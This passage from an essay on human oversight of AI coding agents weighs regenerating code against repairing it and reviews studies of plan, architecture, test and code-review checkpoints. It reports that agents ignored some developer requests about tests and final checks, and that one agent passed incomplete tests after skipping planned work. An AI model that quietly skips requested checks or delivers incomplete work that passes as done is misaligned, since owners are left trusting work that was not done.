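The model's least realistic assumption is that checkpoints are equally spaced. A wrong decision about how to store customers' orders can affect everything that follows, while a wrong colour affects one screen. So it makes sense to put more checkpoints near the start, as Sumner did by reading Bun's porting guide and ownership table before the main run. A real system will also contain more than one mistake. With four independent mistakes instead of one, the best number of checkpoints doubles.

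### Regenerating instead of repairing

If rework becomes cheap enough, a company could stop repairing code. Agents wrote Carlini's compiler for less than $20,000. When something went wrong, the company would correct the specification and have agents generate the whole system again. Naur recommended something similar for programs whose makers have left. Untidy code would matter much less if nobody had to edit it.

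HumanLayer's rebuild shows that starting again can be easier than repairing a codebase nobody has read. It is weak evidence for rebuilding routinely, because the company rebuilt once and then went back to reading its code. Routine rebuilding would also run into three problems that a start-up with a young product can often avoid.

One is stored data, because the potter can replace the shop's software but not its record of who has paid. If the old version stores prices in pence and the new one in pounds, the agents have to convert every past order. If they get it wrong, customers may receive refunds a hundred times too large, and generating the program again won't recover the money.

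Users also come to rely on behaviour that nobody specified. If the potter never decided whether refunds include postage, each new version may decide differently. Agents' choices vary between attempts, as GPT-5.5's choice of language did on *ProgramBench*. The potter could write down every detail, but would first have to notice them all. Using the old program as an oracle would preserve the details, but it would also preserve old mistakes and turn the job into a port.

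The third problem is verification. A person who approves a 60-line repair has 60 lines to read and a limited number of effects to consider. After regeneration, every line is new. Automated tests can be rerun with little effort, and the agents can see from an existing proof about behaviour exactly what they have to prove again. But if people spent 500 hours reading the old version, most of that work is lost, along with whatever confidence the owner had gained from months of trouble-free use.

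These problems are smaller for a part that stores no data and has a precisely defined job, such as the insurer's formula for a driver's premium. Agents could regenerate that part and compare it with the old one on thousands of past quotes, without changing the rest of the system.

Agents also make large repairs easier, which weakens the case for regenerating code instead. Horthy had Fable restructure 5,000 lines of HumanLayer's ugliest interface code. It did roughly what he wanted but introduced some patterns he thought made the code worse. When he asks a model to restructure code without saying how, he almost always throws the result away. Someone still has to judge the new code, whether agents repair a system or regenerate it.

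### Which checkpoints have evidence behind them

Checkpoints on the specification or plan have the most direct evidence, though it comes from small tasks. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers each worked with Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to plan two new features for a bookmark manager they didn't know. They planned one feature in the agent's ordinary plan mode and the other in a tool also called Waypoint, which lets people comment on a plan's individual assumptions and decisions. Agents then carried out all 32 approved plans without further help, and also built the features 16 times with no plan.

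All 48 versions passed every test of the requested features, so those tests can't show whether approving a plan helped. The tests were also incomplete, since one agent passed them after finishing only the server side and leaving out the planned web and mobile changes.

The developers' own requests give a better indication. Agents followed 31 of the 33 requests people added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in ordinary plans, though differences in what people asked for may explain part of this gap. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 without it, and developers did not score significantly better with Waypoint on a quiz about the code and the plan. People approved the plan in both groups, so the comparison is better evidence about how to run a checkpoint than about whether to have one.

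Approval can also become a habit. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer raised nothing about the plan. Felder and colleagues had earlier interviewed ten practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or approving them with little scrutiny. One said that after repeated requests for confirmation, they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Approving a poor plan this way could be worse than having no plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) compared eight kinds of plan over 21,120 agent runs on SWE-bench tasks. Agents fixed more issues with a standard plan than with no plan, but did worse with a poor one. No person approved these plans, so the study supports the value of a good plan but does not show how well people can recognise one.

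The best experiment on architecture also had no human checkpoint. In *Repo0* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2026), agents built Python projects from written requirements. Before any coding, the system drafted a set of components and revised it by fixed rules. It split any component whose jobs were largely unrelated and considered merging components whose jobs mostly overlapped. With GPT-5 mini, skipping this revision lowered the share of benchmark tasks passed from 74% to 61% on a project modelled on the web framework Django, and from 51% to 43% on a smaller one.

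For a third project, a statistics library, Chen and colleagues report 85.5% with the revision but give two different results without it, 73.5% and 81.9%, so the gain was either 12 or 3.6 percentage points. When they let the model restructure the design freely for several rounds, the results got worse. It therefore seems worth examining the architecture before agents write the code, but here software did that rather than a person. The experiment measured only whether the programs worked, so it doesn't show whether people could correct them more easily later.

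At a checkpoint on tests, a person decides what will count as success. Most of the evidence for this checkpoint comes from cases where weak tests let faults through, such as the agents' version of `make`. In the Waypoint study, six of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in steps. A person who approves a plan for testing should therefore confirm later that the agent carried it out.

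The evidence that reading the code helps is mostly observational. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which draws on real sessions with coding agents, vibe-coded commits introduced possible security flaws at 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. A static analysis tool identified the flaws, so some may be false alarms. People may also leave agents alone on different kinds of work, such as prototypes, which could explain part of the gap.

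An owner who needs to understand a program's code has to read it, because trying out the program is not enough. In the study of students' web games, Balepur and colleagues found that how well a game worked barely predicted how well its owner understood it. When they used an agent, weaker programmers made games as good as those of stronger programmers but understood their own games less well.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people should stop reviewing code, because agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply and human reviewers can't keep up. It is hard to dispute that human reviewers can't keep up. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, which would take 50 to 100 hours to read carefully. The claim that agents can serve every goal of review is weaker,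 because AI reviewers may share the blind spots that Monperrus's own N-version experiment found among coding agents. Review also teaches colleagues how the system works, which they don't learn when an agent reviews the code for them.
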